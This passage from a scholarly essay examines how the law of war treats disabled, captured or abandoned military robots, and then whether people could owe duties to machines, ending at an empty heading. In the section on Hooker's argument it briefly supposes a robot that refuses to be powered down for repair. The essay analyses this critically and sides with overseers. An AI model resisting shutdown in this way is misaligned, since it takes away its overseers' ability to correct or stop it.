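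This reasoning is convincing for an organised force that still has its weapons, but weaker for exhausted men who have thrown theirs away. Even then, the law does not require the attacker to judge how likely each man is to fight again. A soldier who wants protection has to stop and make clear that he intends to surrender. The rule is harsh on people who are too frightened to do that, but it is easier to apply during a battle than a case-by-case judgement would be.

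### Why the enemy must stop

Buchan gives two reasons for the duty to spare people who surrender. Someone who has clearly stopped fighting no longer poses a military threat, so killing him serves no military need. Killing him when it achieves nothing is also an affront to his dignity as a human being. The first reason explains why he loses protection if he picks up a gun again. The second better explains why he keeps it even when his enemies might gain something by killing him, as with a captured pilot who could return to the war after an exchange of prisoners.

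The rule against killing soldiers who surrender also benefits both sides. If soldiers expected to be killed after giving up, they would have every reason to fight to the death, and more people on the winning side would die too. The rule works only if a surrendering soldier and the enemy can trust each other.

Fake surrenders destroy that trust. The law forbids perfidy, which means killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by falsely inviting him to trust a legal protection. In Iraq in 2003, according to Jasutis and colleagues, US marines died in at least two ambushes by Iraqis who had pretended to surrender, and US soldiers then became far more likely to shoot those who did not surrender in the expected way. The head of the Sri Lankan army said in 2001 that Tamil Tiger rebels had placed suicide bombers among people surrendering, and that few of his soldiers would risk taking prisoners. He had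 an obvious interest in explaining why his army held so few prisoners. Earlier tricks do not make it lawful to kill someone who has genuinely surrendered, but soldiers who have seen them will probably shoot sooner.

The law of armed conflict protects people who surrender but doesn't require anyone to surrender. Padden (2022) argues in a doctoral thesis that states and individuals may have a duty to surrender on humanitarian grounds. Such a duty would be most plausible once resistance has become fruitless, when US military discipline already permits surrender. It would be much harder to justify for a unit that can still hold the enemy back long enough for other people to escape.

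## Whether a machine can surrender or be captured

The law of armed conflict forbids attacking a soldier who surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight, but it does not protect a robot that has lost its gun or its tracks. The robot is still military equipment, so the enemy may keep firing at it, tow it away or blow it up.

### Why the protection covers only people

Article 41 of Additional Protocol I protects "a person" who is hors de combat (out of the fight), and the equivalent customary rule, which Buchan quotes, covers "anyone" in that position. The Hague Regulations of 1907 protect an enemy who has laid down his arms and surrendered, and an armed robot is one of those arms.

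Buchan's two reasons for sparing people who surrender are that killing them serves no military need and that it violates their dignity. Only the first could apply to a machine, and it is not enough on its own. A wounded soldier may recover and return to the front, so killing him would often bring some military advantage, but the law forbids it because he is a human being. A disabled robot may also return to the front after a few days in a workshop, so destroying it brings the same kind of advantage, and it violates nobody's dignity if the robot has no interests of its own.

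The law already treats crews separately from their machines. If a tank crew surrenders, for instance by turning the gun away and climbing out, the enemy must spare the crew but may still burn the tank. Surrendering in the air is harder. Jasutis and colleagues suggest that a pilot announce it by radio, drop the aircraft's weapons and lower the landing gear, though no signal is universally accepted. The enemy could still shoot down a drone that did all three. The rule that protects people who parachute from an aircraft in distress also does not cover a drone that comes down under its own parachute.

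The law protects some objects, such as hospitals, ambulances and historic monuments, because of what they do for people or mean to them. A gun robot does not gain this protection by breaking down, because its role has not changed. But an evacuation robot that only carries the wounded should keep a medical vehicle's protection when it breaks down.

### Empty wrecks, passengers and white flags

Under Article 52 of the protocol, an object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A robot with a broken track usually meets both conditions, because its owners could repair it, strip it for parts or recover its gun. A burnt-out chassis may meet neither. The protocol classes everything that is not a military objective as a civilian object, so deliberately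 shelling a wreck with no military value is technically unlawful.

No court is likely to try a soldier just for destroying a wrecked machine. The limit matters more when people live beside the wreck. If destroying it brings no military advantage, any civilian harm the attackers expect to cause is excessive.

If a wounded soldier is lying on a disabled gun robot, the enemy may not aim at him, but the robot is still a military objective. Buchan notes that an attack on a lawful target may lawfully cause incidental harm to people who have surrendered, provided the harm is not excessive, and the same reasoning probably applies to the wounded soldier. Soldiers who come to repair the robot are lawful targets unless they surrender, but attackers may not target civilians who come to look at it and must take into account the expected harm to them.

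A commander can also use a robot to signal that people want to surrender. Suppose twelve soldiers in a cellar send out a robot with its gun pointing at the ground and a loudspeaker announcing that they will come out unarmed. The announcement can satisfy the first two parts of Buchan's test, which require a clear act and that the enemy can notice it. The soldiers satisfy the third, unconditional submission, by coming out and following instructions. The enemy must then spare them. The enemy may still shoot the robot, but that would be foolish while the robot is the only way to arrange the surrender.

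A robot carrying a white flag is a less certain case. Many armies treat the flag only as a request to talk, and the Hague Regulations protect the person who carries it. A robot does not fit that wording. But the flag is still evidence that the people who sent the robot want to communicate, and a commander who misuses a flag of truce breaks the law whether a soldier or a robot carries it.

Soldiers who surrender must also stop their machines. If an operator raises his hands while his robot keeps firing, the enemy will probably conclude that the surrender is fake. A future autonomous weapon system that had lost its link to its operator could cause this confusion unintentionally, as the two groups of Argentines did at Goose Green. The soldiers should warn their captors about the robot. The captors may destroy it, but they may not shoot people who have genuinely given up.

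### What happens instead of surrender

A disabled machine's own side may recover or destroy it, or the enemy may capture it. Captured equipment is booty of war, which the ICRC's *Booty of war* defines as arms, equipment, vehicles or other goods taken from the enemy in wartime. It belongs to the capturing state, not to the soldier who finds it. According to the American training text *War Trophies*, US troops must hand in all captured or abandoned enemy material and may keep a piece only if the government designates it a trophy.

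A captured robot is booty and has none of a prisoner's rights. A prisoner of war has to give only his name, rank, date of birth and service number, and his captors may not force him to reveal more. With a robot, they may open it, copy its memory and keep the machine after the war. They may also repair it and send it back to the front, but Article 39 of the protocol forbids them to attack with it while it still carries the enemy's emblems.

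### The American drone in Iran

In late 2011, Iran obtained an RQ-170 Sentinel, an unarmed stealth drone the CIA was using for spying. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. asks Iran to return spy drone* (2011) reports that Iran claimed to have brought it down by electronic warfare about 140 miles (225 km) inside the country, while US officials said it had malfunctioned. The drone should have flown home automatically when it lost its control link. In The Christian Science Monitor's *US considered missions to destroy RQ-170 Sentinel drone lost in Iran*, the analyst Loren Thompson took its failure to return as a sign of a software or mechanical fault. The failure would also fit Iran's account if the interference had disrupted the drone's navigation.

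According to Defense One's *US weighed 3 options for destroying downed RQ-170* (2011), US officials considered three ways to keep the downed RQ-170 drone from Iran: bombing it, sending a team to blow it up, or sending a team to bring it back. One option involved commandos from Afghanistan. The officials chose none of these, partly because Iran could have called a raid an act of war. Former Vice President Dick Cheney later said that President Obama should have ordered an airstrike. Obama instead asked for the drone back, and an Iranian commander refused to return what he called "the symbol of aggression" (Ferran, *Obama*, 2011).

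Iran released photographs of a fairly intact aircraft, and Iranian officials said they were recovering its data and would build a copy. According to the Los Angeles Times, US officials doubted that Iran could reproduce the stealth design and coating. They were more worried that the flight path would reveal what the CIA was watching, and that Iran might offer the drone to China. Losing the records on board may therefore have been worse than losing the aircraft.

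### The glider in the South China Sea

The US Navy underwater glider that China seized on 15 December 2016 was unarmed, and no American account mentions any damage. The unclassified device measured salinity, water temperature and the speed of sound, according to Small Wars Journal's *Statement by Pentagon Press Secretary Peter Cook on Incident* (2016). According to Cronk's *Chinese Seize US Navy Underwater Drone in South China Sea*, a US survey ship, the Bowditch, was trying to recover it and a second glider about 50 nautical miles (93 km) from Subic Bay in the Philippines when a Chinese navy ship sent out a small boat and took it. China returned the glider four days later, near the site of the seizure.

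The U.S. Department of Defense's *Statement by Pentagon Press Secretary Peter Cook* (2016) called the glider a "sovereign immune vessel", meaning that other states may not seize it because it belongs to the US government. So a machine with nobody aboard can have legal protection, but the glider was protected as state property, and only because the US and China were at peace. In a war, China could have kept it as booty.

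The United States was not at war with Iran in 2011 either, so neither case tests the law of booty. They do show that an owner has few options once another state holds the machine.

### The Russian drone over Kostiantynivka

On 5 October 2024, another aircraft shot down a Russian S-70 Okhotnik, an uncrewed stealth jet weighing more than 20 tonnes, over Ukrainian-held territory near Kostiantynivka. Only four prototypes are thought to exist, according to the BBC's *Mystery of Russia's secret weapon downed in Ukraine*. The attacker appears to have been a Russian Su-57 fighter, but neither government had confirmed this, and Jennings notes in *Ukraine conflict* that the video isn't enough to identify it with certainty.

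UK Defence Intelligence believed that Russia had lost control of the drone, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *UK Defence Intelligence comments on Russia downing its own latest drone* (2024). Business Insider cites an assessment by the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, that some Russian sources described what happened next as an accident and others as a deliberate act to keep the technology from Ukraine. Deliberate destruction seems more likely because the fighter had been flying close to the drone, but nobody has confirmed it.

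If that was the aim, it only partly succeeded. The outer wing landed largely intact and the engine, though crushed, was mostly in one piece, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Why Russia Shot Down Its Own S-70 Drone Over Ukraine*. Russia then fired an Iskander ballistic missile at the crash site, but Ukrainian forces had already removed intact parts, according to The EurAsian Times' *Russia's 1st "Stealth" Aircraft Shot Down*, a weaker source. The Ukrainian aviation expert Anatoliy Khrapchynskyi told the BBC that the round engine nozzle and many rivets, visible in photographs, would make the drone easier for radar to detect.

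### When capture costs more than destruction

Capture can cause a further loss, K, on top of the system cost, C_s, because the enemy may gain a working gun, radio codes or a secret design.

In the earlier example of the robot that was nearly cut off, C_m and C_s were both 100, and the chance of losing the robot was 90% if it continued and 85% if it turned back. Suppose that 60% of losses at the front would end in capture, compared with 20% on the way home. The operator could also blow the robot up at once, which gives up both the task and the robot, a loss of 200. The numbers are invented, and the table assumes that the charge always works.

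| Extra loss from capture (K) | Continue | Withdraw | Blow up now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 180 | 185 | 200 |
| 100 | 234 | 202 | 200 |
| 200 | 288 | 219 | 200 |

If there is no penalty for capture (K), the robot should fight on. Once K passes about 14, withdrawing carries a lower penalty than continuing, and when K is 100, blowing the robot up carries a very slightly lower penalty than withdrawing. If the charge fails one time in ten and leaves the robot for the enemy, the penalty for blowing it up is 210 when K is 100, and withdrawing is again the best choice.

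An operator who can keep the charge in reserve may do better by fighting on and setting it off only when the enemy is about to reach the robot. With the same failure rate and a K of 100, the loss is about 185. But the link and trigger must still work at that moment, when damage is most likely to have broken one of them. The risk of capture is therefore a stronger reason to withdraw or destroy a robot early if a later order may not get through.

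At the crossing, the link drops out for seconds at a time, so the operator can't rely on a last-minute order getting through. An explosion would also endanger the infantry. Erasing the robot's codes and recordings and locking its gun would lower K without hurting anyone, though the enemy could still take the gun. Erasing data helps less with a stealth aircraft, because its shape and materials are also secret.

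### Pretending to be disabled

An operator could make an undamaged robot look broken by stopping it in a road and pointing its gun at the ground, then open fire when enemy soldiers walk up to it. This is a lawful ruse, not perfidy under Article 37 of the protocol, because the law does not protect a disabled robot and the soldiers relied only on their belief that it was broken. A soldier who pretends to be badly wounded and then shoots does commit perfidy, because the enemy had a duty to spare him.

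The closest precedent is the battle of Khafji in January 1991, when Iraqi tanks entered the Saudi town with their turrets reversed, then turned their guns forward as the fighting began. The American position, in *Digest of United States Practice in International Law*, is that this was not perfidy, because a reversed turret is not by itself a recognised sign of surrender. Sparrow lists turning the turret as one way a tank crew signals surrender, but along with opening the hatches and getting out. If crewed tanks may approach with their turrets reversed, a robot may surely pretend to have a broken gun mount.

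The trick becomes perfidy when it relies on a protection that belongs to people. A robot might play a recording of a wounded man calling for help, or falsely announce that soldiers in a nearby cellar are surrendering. If the robot then kills someone who responds, the commander who planned this has committed perfidy. Displaying a false red cross or white flag is unlawful even if nobody is hurt. Commanders also need to take more care with a robot that looks like a crewed vehicle, because an enemy who sees a hatch open and a white cloth appear may reasonably think a crew is inside.

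Soldiers could also pretend to surrender by raising their hands to a remote-controlled weapon, then smash it when the operator holds fire. This may not be perfidy under the wording of Article 37, because they have not killed, injured or captured anyone. But they lose their protection, because smashing the robot is a hostile act. They also make the operator more likely to shoot the next people who surrender.

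Lawful tricks can damage trust as well. The Los Angeles Times article *Soldiers Furious Over Report of Trickery* (1991) describes American troops who heard that the Iraqis at Khafji had faked a surrender. The reporter wasn't sure the story was true, but it ended what sympathy the troops still had for the enemy, and one soldier said there would be no "next time". If robots often play dead, soldiers will learn to shoot every motionless one. Destroying an empty robot is no great loss, but some will be carrying wounded soldiers.

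### Charges and booby traps

Enemy soldiers who come to collect a robot are still lawful targets, so an operator may set off its charge while they are beside it. Doing so is an attack, so the operator must first check for civilians as far as is feasible. If the only purpose is to keep the robot out of enemy hands, the explosion might not count as an attack, because it is not violence against the adversary. Even then, Article 57 requires constant care to spare civilians in all military operations. Debris from the S-70 damaged several houses without hurting anyone, according to Hromadske's *Ukrainian troops shoot down a Russian plane*, but people in those houses could easily have died.

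A switch that sets off a robot's explosive charge when someone opens a panel turns the robot into a booby trap. Protocol II to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons defines a booby trap as a device that kills or injures unexpectedly when someone disturbs an apparently harmless object or does something apparently safe. The protocol forbids attaching booby traps to, for example, wounded or dead people, medical equipment and children's toys, but it does not ban all of them. Henckaerts's *Study on customary international humanitarian law* lists a customary rule that also forbids attaching them to objects likely to attract civilians.

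A wrecked robot between two trenches probably isn't such an object. It may become one when the front moves on and civilians return, because children climb on wrecks and adults collect scrap. For states party to the Ottawa Convention, a charge that explodes when a person touches it might also count as a banned anti-personnel mine. A charge that an operator sets off while watching through a camera is much safer, especially if its battery runs out after a few hours so that it can't explode later.

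Soldiers can lose their protection if they destroy equipment after surrendering, so an operator can't surrender and then destroy his machine. If he started a self-destruct timer before surrendering, he should stop it or warn his captors. If he keeps quiet so that the explosion kills them as they accept his surrender, he commits perfidy.

### Soldier and machine side by side

The entries on a soldier's duties describe national military law, mainly that of the United States.

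| Question | Soldier | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to fight on | Must do his utmost until a commander orders him back or resistance becomes hopeless | Has no duty; an operator's orders or stored settings keep it fighting |
| Permission to withdraw | Comes from a commander | Comes from a commander or operator, or from planners in advance |
| Who may surrender | A soldier for himself, or a commander for a unit | No machine can; people may hand it over or use it to signal their own surrender |
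| Protection when disabled | The enemy may not attack him | None, unless it has medical protection or its destruction would bring no military advantage |
| Treatment after capture | Humane treatment as a prisoner of war, and release when the fighting ends | The captor may study, use, scrap or keep it |
| Who answers for a wrong decision | The soldier, and any commander who ordered it | The operator, commander, planner or designer who made the decision |

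The last row applies to autonomous weapon systems too. Schmitt and Thurnher point out that humans are always involved in such systems, because a designer or operator has to program them and someone has to decide to use them in a particular place. Investigators will therefore have someone to question, but that person may not be guilty of anything. If a splinter causes a fault that nobody could have foreseen and someone dies as a result, there may have been no crime.

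Several rules for human soldiers serve no purpose when applied to a machine. Armies punish unauthorised retreat because frightened soldiers want to leave, and a threat of prison has no effect on software that isn't afraid. If a robot leaves its post without orders, engineers should look for the fault. The duty to give quarter and the rules on prisoners exist to protect human life and dignity, so they don't apply to a robot either.

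The rule that withdrawal needs permission still makes sense for a robot, because the infantry at the crossing depend on its fire whether or not it can feel fear. So does the ban on fake surrender, which protects people on both sides. The duty to keep equipment from the enemy also still applies, and may matter more for a secret drone than for a rifle, but it falls on the drone's operators and commanders.

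The exception for hopeless fights lets soldiers stop when their deaths would achieve nothing. A robot has no life to save, but the exception still applies to it because, once its fire no longer protects anyone, each further burst can hit a civilian or a soldier who is trying to surrender.

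## What operators owe a damaged machine

A mechanic who finds a faulty trigger circuit on an armed robot owes a report to the next operator and to anyone who may stand in front of the gun. Most duties concerning damaged machines are, like this one, owed to people rather than to the machines. Soldiers' feelings about their robots also matter if they affect what soldiers do under fire. People could owe something to the machine itself only if it had moral status, meaning that its own interests counted morally. The remote-controlled ground robots in use in 2026 are not serious candidates for moral status, but philosophers have argued about machines that might be.

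### Fault reports

For *The Quiet Professional*, Carpenter (2013) interviewed US bomb-disposal technicians about the unarmed robots they drove every day. One Army technician told her his robot sometimes started spinning in circles on its way to a target. He didn't know why and said it "just happens to robots occasionally".

An unexplained spin in a bomb-disposal robot mostly wastes time, but in a robot with a loaded machine gun it could sweep the muzzle across the operator's own side. A unit that ignores the fault passes the danger on to the next operator and keeps engineers from getting the failure rates they need to calculate when a robot should turn back.

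Ukrainian units earn equipment points for successful missions, so a tired crew gains little by writing up a failed one. Commanders could fix this fairly easily by also awarding points for good fault reports, including those in which the operator admits a mistake.

### Who goes out to fetch it

Ukrainian civilians have repeatedly rescued military robots. Mukhina (2026), in *Ukrainian combat robot gets stuck in mud near Russian border*, reported on 25 November that two residents on bicycles had stopped and pulled a stuck robot free with a rope. In early October, a resident cleared obstacles from the path of a National Guard robot, and its operators finished their mission without losing it, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukrainian civilian risks life to clear path for frontline ground robotic drone* (2026).

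A third case, the mine-damaged robot in the Sumy region, is better documented. Ukraine's 71st Brigade sent another robot to tow it, but the operators could not hook the two together by remote control. A woman cycling past stopped and helped line up the machines. After she left, the operators finished coupling them, and both robots returned to base.

It isn't clear whether anyone asked her to help. Antena 3 reports that she stopped on her own initiative but then followed the soldiers' directions. A channel linked to Russian forces claims that the soldiers ordered her to go, according to the Russian news site Life.ru. The channel offers no evidence and has an obvious motive for making the claim, though the brigade's account isn't neutral either.

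The brigade thanked her and urged civilians to put their own safety first. It also said that spending hours on a task with robots is better than risking human lives. That principle is right, and it implies that the operators should have told her to leave if they could speak to her. Article 58 of Additional Protocol I requires armed forces to take feasible precautions to protect civilians under their control from the dangers of military operations. A stationary robot is a target, and enemy drone pilots may be watching it. A pilot would have only a few seconds to decide whether someone helping to free it is taking a direct part in the fighting, and lawyers could reasonably disagree about that. If she is, she loses the legal protection of a civilian while she helps.

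Soldiers are in a different position, because commanders may order them to take risks. The robot's price is still a poor reason to risk a soldier's life, and a better one is that the robot may later take a soldier's place. Suppose that fetching the robot carries a 2% risk of death, and that each supply trip it then makes spares a soldier a 1% risk. Fetching it saves lives on average if it will make ten more trips, but loses more lives than it saves if it will make only one.

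This argument works only if no spare robot is available. TSN, a Ukrainian news outlet, reported a shortage at the front because of problems with central supply, so the argument may sometimes apply. But most Ukrainian ground robots last about a day, so expecting ten more trips is optimistic. Operators can avoid the question by sending another robot, as the team near Kharkiv did when its evacuation robot got stuck in the mud. Engineers could make that easier by fitting a towing loop that another robot can catch without human help.

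### What stays behind in the field

A robot that nobody recovers can still hurt people. It may contain live ammunition, a demolition charge and a large battery that can catch fire long after the robot is damaged. If a robot carrying 30 kg of explosives to a bunker stalls on the way, it is in effect an unexploded bomb.

Protocol V to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which Russia and Ukraine have both joined, covers explosives that armed forces leave behind. Once active fighting ends, whoever controls the ground must mark these explosives and clear or destroy them as soon as feasible. The side that abandoned them must also, as far as practicable, record where they are so that it can pass the information on. The operator of a remote-controlled robot can easily make this record, since they usually know where the robot was when its video feed stopped.

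Once the last soldier is across the river, nobody should go back for the robot unless its loss would put other soldiers in greater danger. The operator should lock the gun while the link still works, record the robot's position and what it was carrying, and report the failed camera. If people live nearby, someone should warn them to keep away.

### How bomb-disposal teams see their robots

Reports from Iraq and Afghanistan described soldiers who treated robots as comrades. According to Armed Forces Journal's *Robots on the battlefield* (2007), soldiers gave the robots names, honorary promotions and "Purple Hearts", after the American medal for wounded soldiers. Carpenter set out to examine more closely what this behaviour meant.

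Carpenter recruited 23 bomb-disposal personnel in 2011, mostly by asking participants to suggest others. All had trained with ground robots and used them in the field, and she excluded people whose experience was limited to drones or fully autonomous robots. Each participant completed a 12-item questionnaire and gave a long interview in which she could pursue whatever came up.

Nearly everyone Carpenter interviewed described the robot as a machine and a tool. "The reason why we're using robots is because they're expendable," a 26-year-old Army sergeant told her. Many also described the robot as part of themselves. One called it an extension of his hands, and another claimed he could recognise an operator's attitude from the way the robot moved. Some called it "he" or "she" or treated it as a mascot. But Carpenter found little sign that they expected the same things from a robot as from a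 friend.

The most common strong feeling seems to have been irritation. The Army technician whose robot spun in circles said that if his team felt anything towards it, they felt "anger and frustration". Others complained of dead batteries and lost connections. Carpenter calls the mixture of reliance, annoyance and identification the "Robot Accommodation Dilemma".

Frustration with a robot could endanger people more than affection for it does. A technician who no longer trusts the robot may walk up to the bomb himself in a protective suit. An Army team leader also told Carpenter that he sometimes had to go forward because a robot had lost its connection or got tangled in the line to an explosive charge. Nothing in his account suggests that he was fond of the robot.

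The army encourages soldiers to see robots as comrades. In a 2010 recruitment video that Carpenter describes, a sergeant gestures at a robot and calls it the fourth member of his three-man team. The line may have been scripted, but recruits could still conclude from it that leaving a robot behind is like abandoning a colleague.

### The colonel and the minefield

The best-known story about sympathy for a military robot comes from a 2007 Washington Post article by Joel Garreau. Mark Tilden, a physicist at Los Alamos National Laboratory, had built a many-legged robot that cleared mines by stepping on them. He argued in *Biomorphic Robots as a Persistent Means for Removing Explosive Mines* that the only way to be sure of having found and removed a mine is to step on it.

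In the test, the robot lost a leg each time it set off a mine, then got up and continued on its remaining legs. Eventually it was dragging itself forward on one leg. Tilden was delighted, but the Army colonel in command stopped the test. According to Garreau's account, reprinted in Stereophile's *Bonding With the Machine*, the colonel couldn't stand the pathos of the burned and crippled machine and called the test "inhumane".

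The robot should have continued, according to the abort calculation. It was nearly worthless by then, and every further mine it set off was one that no person would step on. But stopping a test does little harm. The colonel might have let the robot continue if his soldiers had needed the path, so the story is weak evidence about combat. The story also comes from a single journalist, and the colonel may have had other reasons he didn't give.

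The colonel's reaction was decent, though it doesn't show that the robot suffered. Someone who feels nothing when a robot struggles on one leg may also feel less when a living creature does. That is a reason to care about the colonel's character, and perhaps about what young soldiers get used to watching.

### Whether attachment changes decisions under fire

An operator who has grown attached to a robot might withdraw it too early, leaving infantry without cover, or send someone to fetch it when he should abandon it. He might also look after it better.

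Carpenter's interviewees said they felt anger and even sadness when a robot was destroyed, but that their attachment did not affect their performance, according to the University of Washington's *Emotional attachment to robots could affect outcome on battlefield*. She suspects that it might. People are poor judges of why they hesitated, and bomb technicians have professional reasons to deny hesitating at all.

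A sample of 23 could also miss a fairly common effect. Even if all 23 had denied any influence, were a random sample and were right about themselves, up to about 12% of all operators could still be affected, at the usual 95% confidence level. Carpenter designed her study to find out how technicians think about robots, not to measure such a rate, and long interviews with a few experienced people were a sensible way to do that.

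Laboratory studies come closer to measuring behaviour. *Empathic Concern and the Effect of Stories in Human-Robot Interaction* (Kate Darling, Palash Nandy and Cynthia Breazeal, 2015) reports that people who scored high on a measure of sympathy hesitated longer when asked to hit a small toy robot with a mallet. The link was stronger when the researchers had given the robot a backstory. *Saving the Robot or the Human?* (Sari Nijssen and colleagues, 2019) found that participants in imaginary dilemmas were less willing to sacrifice a robot to save people if the description gave it feelings. Neither study put anyone in danger, and an operator whose friends are under fire may behave differently.

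A better test would randomly assign operators either a robot they had used for months or an identical replacement, then have them run simulated missions in which the robot is damaged. Researchers would record how often each group withdraws the robot early or sends a person to recover it. They would need about 290 independent decisions in each group to reliably detect a rise in recovery attempts from 20% to 30%. A large army could afford a test of that size.

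Until someone runs such a test, it makes sense not to let operators decide whether to recover their own robots. Any plan that sends a person forward could instead require approval from another officer who has never driven the robot. This would also guard against the more ordinary danger that a crew will take too much risk to get expensive equipment back.

### What moral status would require

Carpenter notes that the US military classifies its working dogs as equipment because its only other category is manpower, but their handlers reject the label. An air force base spokesman said that you can walk away from a damaged tank, "but not your dog". He was right, because a dog can feel pain and fear. Official labels don't change what a dog can feel, nor does giving a robot a rank mean that it has interests of its own.

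Autonomy in the military sense doesn't settle whether operators owe a machine anything either. Lin and colleagues define it as the capacity to operate for extended periods without external control, and they set aside questions of rights and personhood. A weapon system could meet that definition with software no more likely to have feelings than a missile's guidance system.

*The Turing Triage Test* (Sparrow, 2004) proposes a way to tell when a machine has the same moral standing as a person. Sparrow imagines a hospital during a power failure, where a doctor must choose which of two patients to keep on life support. Later, the doctor must choose again, because the remaining power can sustain either the surviving patient or the hospital's intelligent computer, which would otherwise be lost for good. The computer passes the test only if the second choice is the same kind of moral dilemma as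 the first. Sparrow doubts that machines will pass, because we recognise persons partly through expressive faces and bodies that make their grief or remorse believable.

In a military version, one recovery vehicle could bring back either a wounded soldier or a broken robot, but not both. With today's robots, it should clearly bring back the soldier.

The test has a serious weakness, though, because it relies on what people can recognise. People have often failed to see other human beings as their equals, and a paralysed patient who can't move his face can still suffer. The colonel in the minefield made the opposite error when he reacted strongly to a machine that almost certainly couldn't feel anything. Sparrow could answer that a test about persons requires considered judgement rather than a first reaction. Even so, the test sets the bar at equality with a human being, so a dog would fail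 it by always losing to a human patient, even though the dog's pain matters.

### Machines that die gladly

In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (2020), Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argue that if a future AI deserves as much moral consideration as a human being, it should have enough self-respect to appreciate its own value and enough freedom to explore values other than the ones its makers find useful. They therefore object to designing such an AI to want its own destruction. An engineer who believed that a weapon could have interests might try this so that destroying the weapon would not conflict with what it wants.

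In a comic novel by Douglas Adams, breeders have designed a cow that wants to be eaten and cheerfully recommends its own cuts to diners. The cow's agreement doesn't make the meal acceptable, because the breeders produced that agreement to suit themselves. On this view, building a human-grade machine that eagerly drives into a bunker with a bomb is worse than building one that objects, because the eager machine's makers have removed its ability to see what they are taking from it.

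Steve Petersen defends designed servitude in *Designing People to Serve* (2012). His usual example is an artificial person whom engineers build to love doing laundry. He argues that letting it do the washing doesn't thwart its wishes. Its tastes come from its designers, but humans don't choose the evolution and upbringing that shape their tastes either. The engineers also haven't brainwashed anyone, because no earlier person with different wishes existed. Petersen accepts that the same reasoning would cover artificial people of flesh and blood.

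This is a strong reply to the charge that designed desires are not really the machine's own, but it is much less convincing when the desire is for death. A laundry robot can keep doing what it loves for years, whereas a machine that wants to blow itself up gets what it wants once and loses everything else it might have enjoyed. The designers could have given it a desire that left it with a future, but chose not to for their own benefit. Petersen could reply that a machine with different desires would have been a different individual, so this one has no complaint, but the same argument would apply to parents who engineered a child to crave an early death, and few people would excuse them.

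Petersen's best remaining point is that if an army is going to send a feeling machine to its destruction anyway, a willing one may suffer less than a terrified one. Schwitzgebel and Garza don't have to choose between the two, because the army could send a machine that feels nothing. With an exploding robot, the army would give up little or nothing by doing so, because the job requires steering, a camera and a trigger, and the ability to enjoy or dread it would add nothing useful.

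### A machine that agrees to be switched off

John Hooker also argues that people can have duties to machines, but he doesn't base those duties on feelings. He made the argument in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (2018) and later published it with Tae Wan Kim. He calls a machine an agent if people can explain its behaviour both mechanically, through circuits and code, and by reasons that the machine can itself give. In his example, a household robot hasn't done the dishes. When its owner asks why, it answers that its joints are rusting and that its mechanic advised it to avoid water.

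Hooker argues that an owner who routinely deals with the robot in this way must respect its plans, as long as they are ethical. His argument, which comes from Kant, is that whoever overrides another agent for some reason accepts that anyone with the same reason may override him, and so contradicts himself. The owner need not respect an unethical plan, because Hooker thinks that behavior based on incoherent reasons isn't action at all. If the robot wrecks the furniture between mopping the floor and cleaning the toilet, the owner may install a fix that stops the wrecking, but should interfere with nothing else.

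Hooker argues that a fully autonomous robot would agree to be shut down for repair, even though this stops its good behaviour along with the bad. It would agree for the same reason people agree to surgery, because without the repair it can't carry out its duties. He also argues that the owner may not scrap the robot merely because it is old or sometimes defective. He compares that to murder, which is inconsistent with every plan the victim has, and concludes that the owner should fix the robot. He admits that this could lead to a growing number of obsolete machines that nobody may throw away.

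Applied to a future armed robot that could give reasons, the argument would permit a justified shutdown after damage to its camera. It would also mean that an army could not treat the robot as expendable just because replacing it was cheaper than repairing it. The army might still send the robot into danger. Hooker holds that designers can choose a machine's goals without compromising its autonomy, so a robot whose own aim was to protect the infantry could accept a mission that would probably destroy it. His view here is close to Petersen's, and Schwitzgebel and Garza's objection applies to it too.

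The argument is weakest in its reliance on consent. Suppose the damaged robot refuses to power down and gives its reasons. If Hooker counts the refusal as unethical, he can say that it isn't a real exercise of autonomy, and the robot's owner may switch it off anyway. The robot's agreement then makes no difference to what happens. This is reassuring for anyone who needs stop orders to work, but it means that the danger and the need for repair justify the shutdown, rather than the robot's consent.

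The duties Hooker describes are also rather easy to avoid. They depend on people choosing to treat the machine as an agent, which he assumes they will do, but an army could decline to converse with its weapons. Conversely, a manufacturer could attach a fluent chatbot to an ordinary gun robot, and the chatbot's explanations might have nothing to do with how the gun works. It seems more plausible that duties to a machine would depend on whether anything can go well or badly for it. Hooker doubts that machines as we normally conceive them are similar enough to living creatures for that, and he leaves the question for another occasion.

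### Whether current AI systems could have interests

Researchers have begun to study that question in large language models. Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argued in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will be conscious or have interests of their own in the near future. They did not claim that any system was already conscious or had such interests.

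One way to judge whether a machine might be conscious is to look for features that scientific theories associate with consciousness. *Identifying Indicators of Consciousness in AI Systems*, by Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues (2025), derives a list of these indicators from several theories and sets out how to check an AI's design for them. One indicator is a shared workspace that makes information available throughout the system. A system with more of the indicators is a stronger candidate for consciousness. But the theories contradict one another, and all come from research on humans and other animals, so even a system with every indicator might feel nothing.

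Asking the system whether it feels anything is of limited use, because language models learn from human writing about feelings. Jack Lindsey (2025), a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, tried to get around this problem in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He inserted the internal pattern for a concept into a running model and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. The best models named the concept about 20% of the time. This suggests a limited and unreliable ability to report on internal states, which a system could have without experiencing anything.

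Anthropic has taken some precautions despite the uncertainty. In August 2025, it let two of its models end persistently abusive conversations, and in November it promised to preserve the models it had released instead of deleting them on retirement. In January 2026, it published a statement of the values it wants its models to have, which describes their moral status as deeply uncertain. Anthropic's motives for raising the subject are mixed, because it sells these models and the idea of a machine with feelings attracts attention.

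All of this work concerns large general-purpose models in data centres, not weapons. A typical ground robot runs small programs for its motors, radio and camera. The findings would become relevant if an army put a large model in charge of an armed machine. Even then, blowing up the machine might not destroy the model, because identical copies could be running elsewhere. Those copies would largely resolve the concern about death, but they wouldn't reduce any suffering before the explosion.

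### Cheap precautions

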